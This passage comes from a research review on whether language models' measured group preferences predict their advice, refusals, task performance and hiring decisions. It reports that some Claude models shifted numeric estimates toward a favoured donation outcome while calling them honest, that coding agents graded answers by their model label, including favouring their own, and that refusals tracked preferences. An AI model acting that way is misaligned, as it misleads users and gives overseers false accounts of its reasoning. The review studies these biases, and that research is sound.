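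Models' awareness of being tested probably explains little of the difference. Gao and colleagues showed models one profile at a time, and no model in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment described that format as a fairness test without being prompted. The benefit question is a much more obvious test because the model must choose which of two named groups should gain, yet it produced the stronger preference.

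### Whether utilities guide behavior

These comparisons all assume that a fitted utility describes something the model uses in other tasks. It could instead only summarize the model's answers to one kind of question.

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with writing competitions is the strongest evidence for the second view. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, but work done for a preferred outcome won only 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

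Other parts of the prompt did change the quality of the work, so the test could detect a difference. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better text in 61.2% of comparisons. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no funded cause. Consequences can therefore affect performance, at least when they are bad enough, but saving people from a less favored country may not be bad enough.

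A screener decides directly who gets something, however, which is closer to giving advice than to writing an essay. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested both kinds of behavior in five models from two unnamed developers. They first asked each model which of two possible recipients of a donation it preferred, for every pair among 72 recipients. They then measured, in separate sessions, whether the preferences predicted the model's advice, its refusals and its performance:

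| Behavior | Relationship with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients a user should support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to give advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with a donation for correct answers | Higher for preferred recipients in two models, lower in one, no clear relationship in two |
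| Success on longer tasks using software tools | No significant difference |

Even where accuracy followed preferences, the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The longer tasks covered only ten recipients per model, so they could have missed an effect of that size.

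The near-perfect correlations for advice also need some caution, because asking which recipient a model prefers is almost the same as asking which one a user should support. The second prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their preferences. A hiring prompt instead supplies a job and a set of qualifications, so there are criteria for a good answer, as in the reading test. But the answer also decides who benefits, as in donation advice.

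Preferences can also influence answers meant to be objective. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user told the model that an estimate above a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the reverse. Most models' estimates shifted toward the side that would fund the good cause. Claude models often adjusted their figures until they landed on that side, while stating that the estimate was honest.

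Another of their tests resembles a name-based audit in which the applicants are AI models. Coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to answers labeled as coming from more capable models. Claude Code also graded answers labeled as Claude's above those labeled as GPT-4o's. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

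In a third test, a user asked for a random choice between two leisure activities. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred in a separate session. Preferences may therefore matter most when nothing else decides the answer, which is consistent with the larger gaps when models must choose between equally qualified candidates.

Betley and colleagues name Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment as the closest earlier example of such hidden influence. They also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This conflicts with the writing results, but the tasks are too different for either result to refute the other. They describe many of the biases they found as small.

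Preferences can also change with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to one-off questions designed to measure preferences with their decisions in strategic games. The answers implied much more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the decisions did. If the same holds for demographic groups, a benefit question would overstate how much a model favors some groups in a task that has its own goal.

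### Inferring preferences from the decisions themselves

Researchers can instead skip the abstract question and infer a model's preferences from the decisions they care about. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis with GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated which penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the model's decisions.

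The models' decisions were fairly consistent with a set of such costs, but the models struggled to adopt costs that the prompt specified. When asked to state the costs they used, they gave answers that matched their decisions poorly, and substantially worse than costs inferred from the decisions. This is a reason to trust hiring audits over direct questions about groups for predicting hiring.

The method could also show what lies behind a hiring gap. Suppose that a model estimates the probability p that an applicant can do the job, and that c is the cost of advancing an unsuitable applicant and m the cost of rejecting a suitable one. Advancing has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)c is less than pm, which means:

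p > c / (c + m)

If the two costs are equal, the bar is 50%. If rejecting a suitable applicant costs 1.5 times as much, the bar falls to 40%. Now consider two ways in which a Black name could get a yes where a white name gets a no (the numbers are invented):

| | Estimated chance, white name | Bar, white name | Estimated chance, Black name | Bar, Black name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different costs | 45% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
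| Different beliefs | 45% | 50% | 52% | 50% |

The callback gap is the same in both cases, but only the first involves a preference comparable to a group utility, because the model accepts a greater risk of error for one group. In the second, the model applies the same standard to both groups but makes different predictions about them. Wang and colleagues note that their results do not show whether models' inferences from race and gender are accurate.

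### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured both group utilities and hiring decisions in the same models. Sainath leaves the connection to hiring as an open question. In the closest work, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used hiring decisions alone to estimate how much a model values different signals of productivity. It found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the same signal carried different weight for different combinations of demographic traits, much as skill did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

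A combined test could use existing materials. Castleman and colleagues built pairs of equally qualified resumes that indicate race and gender through either a name or an award from a professional association for that group. Their nine models include GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could ask those models to choose who should receive a benefit, once with group labels and once with the names from the resumes. This would separate the effect of using labels instead of names from the effect of asking about benefits instead of hiring. If utilities guide hiring, the models with the widest gaps between names in the benefit test should also have the most lopsided hiring decisions, and each model should favor the names with the highest utilities most in hiring.
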